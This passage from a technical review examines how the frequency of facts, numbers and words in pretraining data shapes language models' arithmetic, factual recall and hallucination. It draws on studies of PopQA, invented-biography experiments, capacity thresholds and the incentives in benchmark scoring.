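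This is good evidence that a model can learn a procedure from many worked cases, but the method has limits. The 5 million documents hold 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, and the documents crucial for reasoning might be so rare that the sample missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, and they are probably right. Their calculation also covers only some of the model's weights, treats the attention layers as fixed and ignores the later fine-tuning. It estimates changes in the probability of an answer, which may not change accuracy. When they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and trained again, accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones, but they could not run this test for pretraining.

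Ruis and colleagues' result conflicts less with the earlier ones than it seems to. They chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, while GPT-J solved barely a third of its multiplications. They also never compared accuracy on common and rare numbers. A model can learn a procedure from documents that demonstrate it and still default to common numbers or words at steps where its predictions are uncertain. Some procedures are also rarer than others, and GPT-4 may have failed at a shift of 2 because few documents demonstrate one. Ruis and colleagues say they are not claiming that reasoning is independent of pretraining statistics.

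Changing the training data is a more direct test. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before the usual language, code or mathematics, and this improved the later training. The abstract data contains few of the facts found in ordinary text, so the gain supports the idea that models learn procedures partly separately from facts. The result doesn't establish where any particular model learned to multiply.

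### The compressed number line

How unevenly numbers appear in training data may also affect how models represent them. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reported that models arrange numbers in order along a line, with neighbours closer together as the numbers grow. On a fully logarithmic line, 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000. Another group had found even spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both findings are right, since a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

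In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues asked whether the training corpus causes the compression in models' internal representations of numbers. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four corpora and fitted the counts to a power law, count(*N*) ∝ *N*^α. If α is −1, the number 1,000 appears a tenth as often as 100; if α is −0.5, it appears about a third as often. For each of nine models trained on those corpora, they then found the direction along which the internal vectors for numbers varied most and measured how compressed the numbers were along it.

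Models trained on corpora with a flatter distribution of numbers, and so more large ones, had less compressed number lines. Models with less compression were also more accurate at judging which of two numbers is larger. This fits the idea that a model represents large numbers less distinctly because they appear less often in its training data, but the evidence is only correlational. The nine models were trained on only four corpora, so there are just four distributions to compare, and the corpora differ in many other ways.

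Models can still distinguish numbers whose representations are compressed. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered exact values almost perfectly from the input vectors of number tokens by looking for wave-like patterns instead of a straight line. The precision with which they could recover the values explained a large part of the models' mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the vectors to fit the pattern more closely reduced those mistakes. If rare numbers have less precise vectors, that would be one way frequency could contribute to the multiplication gap, but the correlation with corpus counts concerns the spacing between numbers, not the precision of their vectors.

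### The words of test questions

Frequency also matters for tests that don't involve numbers. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) compared the words in test questions with the words in pretraining data. More overlap mostly went with better results on tasks that require using language for a purpose, as opposed to applying rules of grammar. Replacing words while keeping the meaning made results worse on both kinds of task, though less so on the grammatical ones.

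*FreqBLiMP* (2026) helps explain the difference. It tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, in versions with common, rare and very rare words. Rare words made the sentences less probable, as expected, but reduced accuracy only modestly. Accuracy dropped most clearly where the right choice depends on knowing something about a particular word, such as which objects a verb can take. A model can apply an agreement rule to a noun it has rarely processed, but it has to learn how each verb is used from examples of that verb.

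Observational results like these don't show whether the words or the subject matter causes the difference. The popularity of the answer options also complicates multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) notes that the correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones, and that popularity is confounded with question difficulty in ordinary tests.

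Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different corpora. They measured the match between a corpus and a test by cross-entropy, −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*), where *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the test and *P*(*w*) its share of the corpus. Cross-entropy is lower, and the match closer, when the test's words make up more of the corpus. Doubling every test word's share of the corpus would lower it by one bit. Across three model sizes and four corpora, accuracy on all ten tests was higher when the match was closer.

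They then held the source corpus and the amount of training fixed and changed only which documents the model trained on. Keeping the documents whose words best matched a group of seven tests raised accuracy on those tests by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Choosing documents by their words also changes the subject matter, as did Chan and colleagues' selection of passages to even out the country counts. Part of the gain may therefore come from the facts and explanations in those documents.

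## Facts about well-known and obscure subjects

Factual recall means answering from what a model stored in training. It depends on frequency more directly than arithmetic does, because a model can't work out a missing fact with a general procedure. It also matters whether a model that lacks the answer admits this or makes something up.

### Trivia questions and relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues took factual questions from two large test sets and counted the documents that mention both each question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Counting all documents that mention the subject, or all that mention the answer, was less informative, and neither count correlated with accuracy among questions where the two appear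 together in fewer than five documents. Thousands of documents about Dante apparently do little to help a model answer a question about his birthplace unless some of them also mention Florence.

Their retraining experiment, in which removing relevant documents lowered accuracy most on questions that had many of them, is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers. It is weaker evidence about how accuracy varies with the number of relevant documents. The model, which had 4.8 billion weights, already did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so its accuracy on them could not fall much. The researchers also removed all the relevant documents for each of the 100 questions sampled at each frequency level, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing only some of them.

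*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article instead of counting anything in a corpus. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata with templates such as "Who was the director of …?" Page views reflect what people look up rather than what they write, so they are a rougher guide to training data than a count, but they can also be used with closed models.

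Accuracy rose with popularity for almost all of the 16 types of question. The correlation was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion weights and about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. The main exception was naming the country a place is in, where the models did well even on obscure places, probably because a place's name often indicates its country. For questions about colour, models often gave a common answer, such as red. A model can therefore answer a question about an obscure subject correctly by guessing well.

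The two studies differ on how much larger models help with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%; larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues suspect that the older test sets mostly cover popular subjects, so that even their "rare" questions are not especially rare.

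Even on the more optimistic reading, progress is slow. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on the rare questions. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because they fitted a line over less than three orders of magnitude in model size and extended it by almost seven more.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of four designs, with 172 to 432 million weights, on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of each fact, then had the models rank possible answers. On facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, accuracy ranged from 79% to 89%, and the larger models had no consistent advantage. On rarer facts, accuracy ranged from 26% to 33%, and the larger model of each design did better. This differs from the PopQA results,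 where size helped with popular facts.

Models also learn common facts earlier in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an OLMo model through six checkpoints in several languages. The link between a fact's frequency and its recall appeared early and grew stronger as training went on.

Giving a model the relevant text removes much of its dependence on frequency. With a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, a model with 2.7 billion weights beat an unaided GPT-3 on the least popular PopQA questions. But for 10% of all PopQA questions, GPT-3 answered correctly by itself and incorrectly with the retrieved paragraph, usually because the paragraph didn't contain the answer.

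### One formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

The program SourceVerify then searched scholarly databases for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record, raising the score for each matching detail and lowering it for each contradicted one. The researchers multiplied this score by another language model's rating of how relevant the reference was to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. On a sample of 288 references, the program agreed with human reviewers 94.4% of the time and never accepted a fabricated reference. Smith is a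 co-founder of SourceVerify, so the agreement figures exclude Smith's ratings.

The formula is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of weights in the model. The paper doesn't give its unit, but the published coefficients match the published scores if *P* is in billions. *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. Because both enter as logarithms, a tenfold increase in *P* always adds α to the sum, and a tenfold increase in *S* always adds β. The constant γ raises or lowers the whole curve. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 for very negative sums, 0.5 when the sum is zero, and close to 1 for large positive sums.

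Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They obtained α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. For a model with 70 billion weights and a topic with 10,000 works, about as many as there are on voter turnout, the sum is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19, or about −0.62. Multiplying either the number of weights or the number of works by ten gives the following predictions.

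| Weights | Works on the topic | Sum | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 10,000 | −0.62 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 100,000 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| 700 billion | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

By this formula, a topic would need about 1,600 times as many works to match the gain from a model ten times larger. The gain also depends on the starting score. At a quality score of 0.9, ten times as many works would raise the score only to about 0.93.

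This flattening at both ends may explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about the effect of model size. The least popular facts in PopQA were probably so far down the curve that none of the models could recall many of them, while the most common facts in Wikipedia were near the top of the curve for all eight small models. In both cases, size made the most difference for facts in between. The tests also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

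The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Within single model families, the formula explains 74 to 94%, but two of the four families had only three models each, and it is fairly easy to fit a line closely to three points. Much of the remaining variation comes from how developers trained their models. The 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05 respectively, and two Llama models, both with 70 billion weights, scored 0.61 and 0.45.

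*S* counts scholarly works on a topic, not training documents, and Smith and colleagues had no access to any of the models' training data. *S* also affects how hard the request is. A model asked about energy can choose from more than 8 million works, including some very famous ones, while OpenAlex lists only 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a larger *S* means more distinct facts as well as more repetition of each. So β doesn't measure the effect of including ten times as many documents about a topic in the training data.

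The citation counts of the references that models got right are better evidence that frequency matters. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Widely cited papers presumably appear in more training documents, so small models seem to recall mainly the most repeated references, while large models also recall less common ones. The smallest models could barely do the task. A Llama model with 1 billion weights produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

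### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In a space with *N* dimensions, at most *N* directions can be at right angles to each other. If a model has to represent more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and retrieving one concept also picks up a little of the others:

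readout = signal from the concept + sum of its overlaps with other concepts

Two concepts stored as random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. A larger model therefore has less interference. The account also assumes that a concept's signal grows with its frequency *f* in the training data, as *f*^*b* for some positive *b*. The model recalls the concept when the signal exceeds the interference, that is, when *f*^*b* × √*N* > 1.

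Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, *b* log *f* + ½ log *N*. If *N* grows as a power of the number of weights, and *f* as a power of the number of works on the topic, the sum has the same form as the fitted formula. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, followed roughly the same trend as dense models when plotted by total weights, as expected if interference depends on the size of the whole network.

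However, the account assumes three power laws, and the data show only their combined effect. The researchers chose the sigmoid because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and describe it as "motivated by but not derived from" the idea of superposition. They say the data are consistent with the curve but don't rule out others. A simpler account might explain the data equally well. If a model can store only about two bits of knowledge per weight, as other experiments suggest, and the most repeated facts fill that space first, larger models would still score higher and rare topics would still have the lowest scores.

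Extrapolating the formula is also risky. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though the rounded coefficients in their paper give about 33 trillion. Both figures far exceed the 405 billion weights of the largest model used in the fit.

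### The order of the two names

Co-occurrence counts ignore which term comes first, but the order can affect what a model recognises. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage or being siblings. An OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights accepted the statement that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected the statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

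To test this more widely, He and colleagues counted names in Dolma, the open corpus released with the OLMo models. They chose pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other much less often, then asked models yes-or-no questions with the names in each order. The table shows the proportion of true marriages that the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model recognised, using pairs that Wikidata lists with the more frequent name first.

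| Mentions of the less frequent spouse | Frequent name first | Frequent name second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both spouses had at least 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference. The effect was smaller for siblings and mostly negligible for places that share a border. Pairs that Wikidata lists with the less frequent name first showed the same effect in the opposite direction, so Wikidata's ordering can't be responsible.

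He and colleagues conjecture that writers usually make the better-known person the subject of a sentence, and in English the subject generally comes first. A model learns by predicting later words from earlier ones, so it would get more practice predicting the obscure name from the famous one than the reverse. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often each order appears in the corpus.

The test has two other weaknesses. The comparison uses true statements, so a model that tends to answer yes when a sentence opens with a familiar name would produce the same pattern. The frequency counts also combine mentions under all of a person's aliases, and Gottesman and colleagues found that searches that include aliases return many irrelevant passages. Still, the differences between the frequency bands are large enough that moderate errors in the counts probably don't explain them.

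### Facts that appear only once

Some errors on rare facts may be unavoidable for a base model, which has been pretrained but not tuned further. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can only guess the date unless the training text stated it.

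Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. If a statement picked at random had been added last, there is a 20% chance that it would have been the first to give that person's birthday. So about 20% of the birthdays in more text from the same source would probably belong to people whose birthdays were not in the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

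A base model learns to imitate its training text, which states the birthdays of obscure people as confidently as those of famous ones. If the model states birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as real text does, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%. This figure comes from using the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text to estimate the share that are missing from it. The argument holds even if the model gets the once-seen birthdays right.

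The formal result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of statements, and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, one takes all the answers that the model rates as more probable than 1/*E* and compares the total probability it gives them with how often they occur in real text. If the two differ, the model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities, so pretraining should make δ small. In the birthday example, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is close to zero. With only a million statements it drops to about 8%, and with a thousand it falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

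The bound has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues state. A system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no such errors. It isn't calibrated in the sense the bound requires, because it no longer imitates the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that these errors are inevitable only for base models. The bound also assumes that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If users ask mostly about famous people, they will get fewer wrong answers than the bound implies.

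Models also make mistakes about facts that appear many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to publications. Yet Smith and colleagues found many invented references, even on topics with hundreds of thousands of works. Kalai and colleagues allow for other causes, including models that fit their training data poorly, which could happen because of limited capacity, as in the account based on interference. The bound therefore covers information that is missing from the corpus, and failures to recall information that is there need another explanation.

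### Guessing and abstaining

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, and this could teach it to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage such admissions. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% confident.

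Some tests already penalise mistakes. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and leaves the score unchanged for an abstention. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 50%.

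Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the current version of the benchmark, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8%, so a model doesn't need to know much to abstain.

The rate can also change while accuracy holds steady. It fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the later results because they come from an older set of questions. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

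Frequency alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, because a fact that is rare in one company's training data is probably rare in the others' too. How often a fact appears affects whether a model can recall it. When a model can't recall a fact, whether it guesses or abstains seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it after pretraining.

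## Invented biographies and the threshold for learning a fact

Counting names in the training text gives only a rough estimate of how often a model was exposed to a real fact. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing people. A program gives each person a name and picks a birthday, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, then writes sentences that state them. No other text contains these details, so researchers can count every exposure. Because the details are random, researchers also know how often a guess would be right.

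### Why varied wording matters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model can answer questions using facts from ordinary prose, or only if its training data included similar questions. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

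When each person had one biography, with its six sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. Repetition alone didn't help much, as a larger model still did badly after 1,350 passes over the single biographies.

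To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal vectors at successive points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the classifier could hardly ever predict the employer until the word just before it. The model had apparently linked the employer to earlier details, such as the birthday and university, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always right as soon as the name had appeared. A hundred exposures in different words can therefore be far more useful than a hundred copies of one sentence, even though the raw count is the same.

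### Bits per weight

A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), measures in bits how much information a model can store. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A birthplace picked from 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all the details of one person take about 47.6 bits. If the model's remaining loss on birthplaces is 1 bit, the model must have stored about 6.6 bits about each one.

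Models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each invented person, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights could hold the details of roughly 4 million people. The exact figure is open to dispute, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight, from work that separated memorisation from generalisation.

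Those models trained only on the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li then added "junk" until it made up seven-eighths of the text. The junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared even once. After 100 exposures to each of the original people, the model had stored only a twentieth as much about them as it did without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, it stored nearly as much as it had after 100 exposures without junk. When the extra text instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, it did not reduce how much the model stored about the original people.

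### Biographies mixed with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used real web text instead of junk and found that longer training could fail to help. They mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and trained models with the Pythia architecture and 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each time a biography appeared, they shuffled its sentences and picked a new wording for each. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

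The table shows the results for a model with 70 million weights, trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Recall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed share, small models recalled almost nothing, and recall rose quickly to more than 60% once the model passed a critical size. The lower the share, the larger this critical size was. For a model with 410 million weights and 1.28 million people to learn, recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% at a share of 40%. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump isn't just a result of marking whole answers right or wrong.

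The evidence for the largest models is weaker. The model with 6.9 billion weights, which had 10,000 people to learn, also showed a jump. But it trained on only 1 billion tokens, too few to show much about what a model of that size would eventually learn.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a low share of biographies in the training data only slows learning down. They kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-weight model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost none of them. The model was large enough to hold them, since the details of 320,000 people come to about 15 million bits and it could store 140 million at 2 bits per weight.

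The biographies made up a fifth of the training text, but they were split among 320,000 people, so each one appeared only about once in every 160 million tokens. By Chan and colleagues' count, even Luxembourg appears about once in every 570,000 tokens of the OLMo 2 corpus.

If a fixed number of exposures were enough, halving the biographies' share of the training data would double the training needed. This was roughly true for shares above 40%. Below that, the training needed to reach 40% recall rose much faster. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than twice the training predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. Changing the batch size made little difference, which suggests that learning depends on how often a biography appears per token, not per weight update.

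### Where limited capacity goes

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a fully trained model as an ideal learner that can store only *M* bits and uses them for whatever lowers its average loss the most.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the model's predictions depend on a fact. Storing one bit of that fact removes one bit of loss from each of those predictions, so it lowers the average loss by *f* bits.

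The alternative is to spend that bit of capacity on web text, where each extra bit helps less than the one before. The loss on web text falls with capacity roughly as

*L*(*M*) = *C* + *A* × *M*^(−*a*)

where *C* is the loss that no model can avoid, *A* sets the scale, and *a* describes how fast the loss falls as the model grows. The gain from one more bit is the steepness of this curve, which is *aA* × *M*^(−(*a* + 1)). When the facts make up a small part of the training text, the ideal learner therefore stores a fact only if

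*f* > *aA* × *M*^(−(*a* + 1))

The right-hand side is the threshold frequency. Since *a* and *A* are constants, it is proportional to *M*^(−(*a* + 1)).

For example, suppose that using one more bit of capacity for web text would lower the average loss by 3 billionths of a bit. Using it for a fact that matters for 2 predictions in every billion would lower the loss by only 2 billionths, so the ideal learner leaves the fact out. More training doesn't change this, because the fact still comes up just as rarely. A larger model has already stored the more useful patterns in web text, so using one more bit there might lower the loss by only 1 billionth. In that case, the ideal learner would store the fact.

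The jump is sharp because all the invented people come up equally often, so they all cross the threshold together. Without web text, no other text competes with them for the model's capacity, and the amount stored grows with the size of the model, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. The same reasoning may explain why longer training overcame the junk data in their experiments. Each junk person was too rare to be worth storing, so the junk could slow learning without permanently taking up capacity.

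To test the predicted exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared at different rates, with biographies making up 1% of the text. For each model size, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the most common group with recall below 80%. The threshold fell as the models grew, with an exponent of 1.152. They also measured how fast the loss on web text fell and obtained *a* = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283.

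According to the prediction, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 10^1.283, or about 19, times rarer. The measured exponent gives 10^1.152, or about 14 times. This is about midway between the prediction and the 10 times that would follow if the threshold were inversely proportional to model size. Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every experiment with different random starts, so it is hard to say how much the gap between prediction and measurement matters.

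Smith and colleagues' formula for scholarly references implies a factor of about 1,600, far above all of these figures, but it is based on the number of works on a topic rather than the number of exposures to a fact.

### Recalling more people by training on fewer

If the threshold depends on how often each person comes up, discarding some biographies should help the model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-weight model and 1.28 million people. They discarded biographies at random but kept the share at 20%, so each remaining one came up more often.

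| Biographies kept | People kept | Recall across all 1.28 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 0.42% |
| 62.5% | 800,000 | 1.22% |
| 56.25% | 720,000 | 39.81% |
| 50% | 640,000 | 37.46% |
| 25% | 320,000 | 23.53% |

When the training data included biographies of 720,000 people, the model recalled about 71% of the details in them. With 800,000 people it recalled almost none, although each person came up only about 10% less often. Discarding biographies also harmed the model's other abilities less than raising their share of the training data did. With 720,000 people at a share of 20%, the average score on five general tests was 1.1 points lower than for a model trained without biographies. Using all the biographies at a share of 30% lowered the score by 2.1 points, and recall was still near zero.

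Another way to make facts appear more often is to state them in fewer words. Gu and colleagues trained a partly trained Pythia model further on data that was 10% biographical text, made up of the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each. They then added short entries that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model recalled four times as many birth dates. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model recalled 20 times as many. Part of this gain may come from the format, since a short entry puts the birth date right next to the name.

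These results also matter for choosing training data, because developers often test a data mixture on a small model first, and a small model may learn nothing from a collection of facts that a larger one would learn.

Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for learning a procedure. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, then mixed the collection with web text. Accuracy again stayed low until the model size or the collection's share of the mix passed a critical value. In one typical run, the model was trained on fewer than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of a random test set, so the models weren't just memorising answers.

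The capacity argument explains this result less well. A rule for calculating slopes applies to every pair of points, so it should take up very little space compared with the predictions it improves, and an ideal learner should store it among the first things it learns. The rule's threshold may depend more on how hard it is to discover during training.

### The plateau before recall

Models can also go through a long period of near-zero recall when they train only on biographies. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with about 44 million weights through training and found three phases. The model first learned which answers are common, such as which words can follow "was born in". Its performance then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach without knowing anything about specific individuals. It began to recall people's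 details only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Attention is how a language model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. To predict Gracie Howell's birthplace, the model has to use her name, but early in training it relied mostly on the surrounding words. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau, which is good evidence that the missing attention patterns had caused the delay.

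Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. They made the *i*-th most common person appear in proportion to *i*^(−α), so that α = 0 makes everyone equally common and α = 1 gives Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. A model can apparently develop the attention patterns from the common people and then use them for everyone else. But the rare people come up less often, so the model takes longer to learn about them once the plateau ends. Training first on a small group of people and later on everyone equally gave better final results than any fixed distribution they tried.

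The sharp drop between 720,000 and 800,000 people may also have occurred because the model, with more people to learn, was still on the plateau when training ended. This is less likely for the smaller model, which recalled almost nothing even after 3,000 exposures. But in the corresponding test, the 410-million-weight model had only about 200 exposures to each person, so it could still have been on a very long plateau.

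### How well the assumptions hold

An ideal learner would fill its capacity regardless of how many times each fact was repeated, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures to each fact as after 100. They also found that junk text reduced the amount stored by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when each useful biography began with a special marker. The marker didn't make any fact more common, so frequency and capacity can't fully explain what a model learns.

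In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models on many tasks at once in a simplified setting and also found that small models use their capacity for the common tasks. When they held back a rare task for many steps and then reintroduced it, a small model learned a little but lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Larger models kept what they had learned and added to it at the next exposure. A large model soon makes few errors on the common tasks, so training on them changes its weights less and overwrites less of what it has learned about the rare ones.

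Huang and colleagues then added new tasks at set frequencies to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. This result fits the capacity argument's prediction of which models fail, but not entirely its explanation of why. If smaller models fail because they forget between exposures, the spacing of the exposures should matter too, whereas an ideal learner would store the same facts in any order.

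*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) puts more emphasis on the speed of learning. It proposes that some abilities need several parts of the model to line up by chance, and that a partial arrangement brings no benefit. In experiments with small Pythia models, an ability appeared in all ten runs where the share of relevant text was above a certain level and in none of the twelve below it. This mechanism might explain the threshold for slopes better than a shortage of capacity does. But Dong tested abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence, not factual recall, so the results support this explanation only indirectly.

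Another assumption is that all the facts are alike. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so they would cross the threshold at different times. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide the jump in a varied source such as Wikipedia. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a smoother pattern even for invented facts. When the researchers added such facts to the pretraining data of models with 360 million weights, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, which can reveal partial knowledge that a test of exact recall misses.

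The number of exposures needed also varies widely between experiments. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a study of 400,000 invented profiles in which a model with about 253 million weights reached roughly 40% accuracy on people who appeared only four times. The capacity argument allows for this variation, because the threshold depends on the rest of the training text. It also implies that a fact's relative frequency matters more than the number of times it appears, which conflicts with some of the experiments on repeated passages in the next section.

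Gu and colleagues also looked for the threshold in existing models, using PopQA questions and measuring the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. They defined a model's threshold as the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the threshold generally followed a power law, falling as model size increased, although the exponent differed between families.

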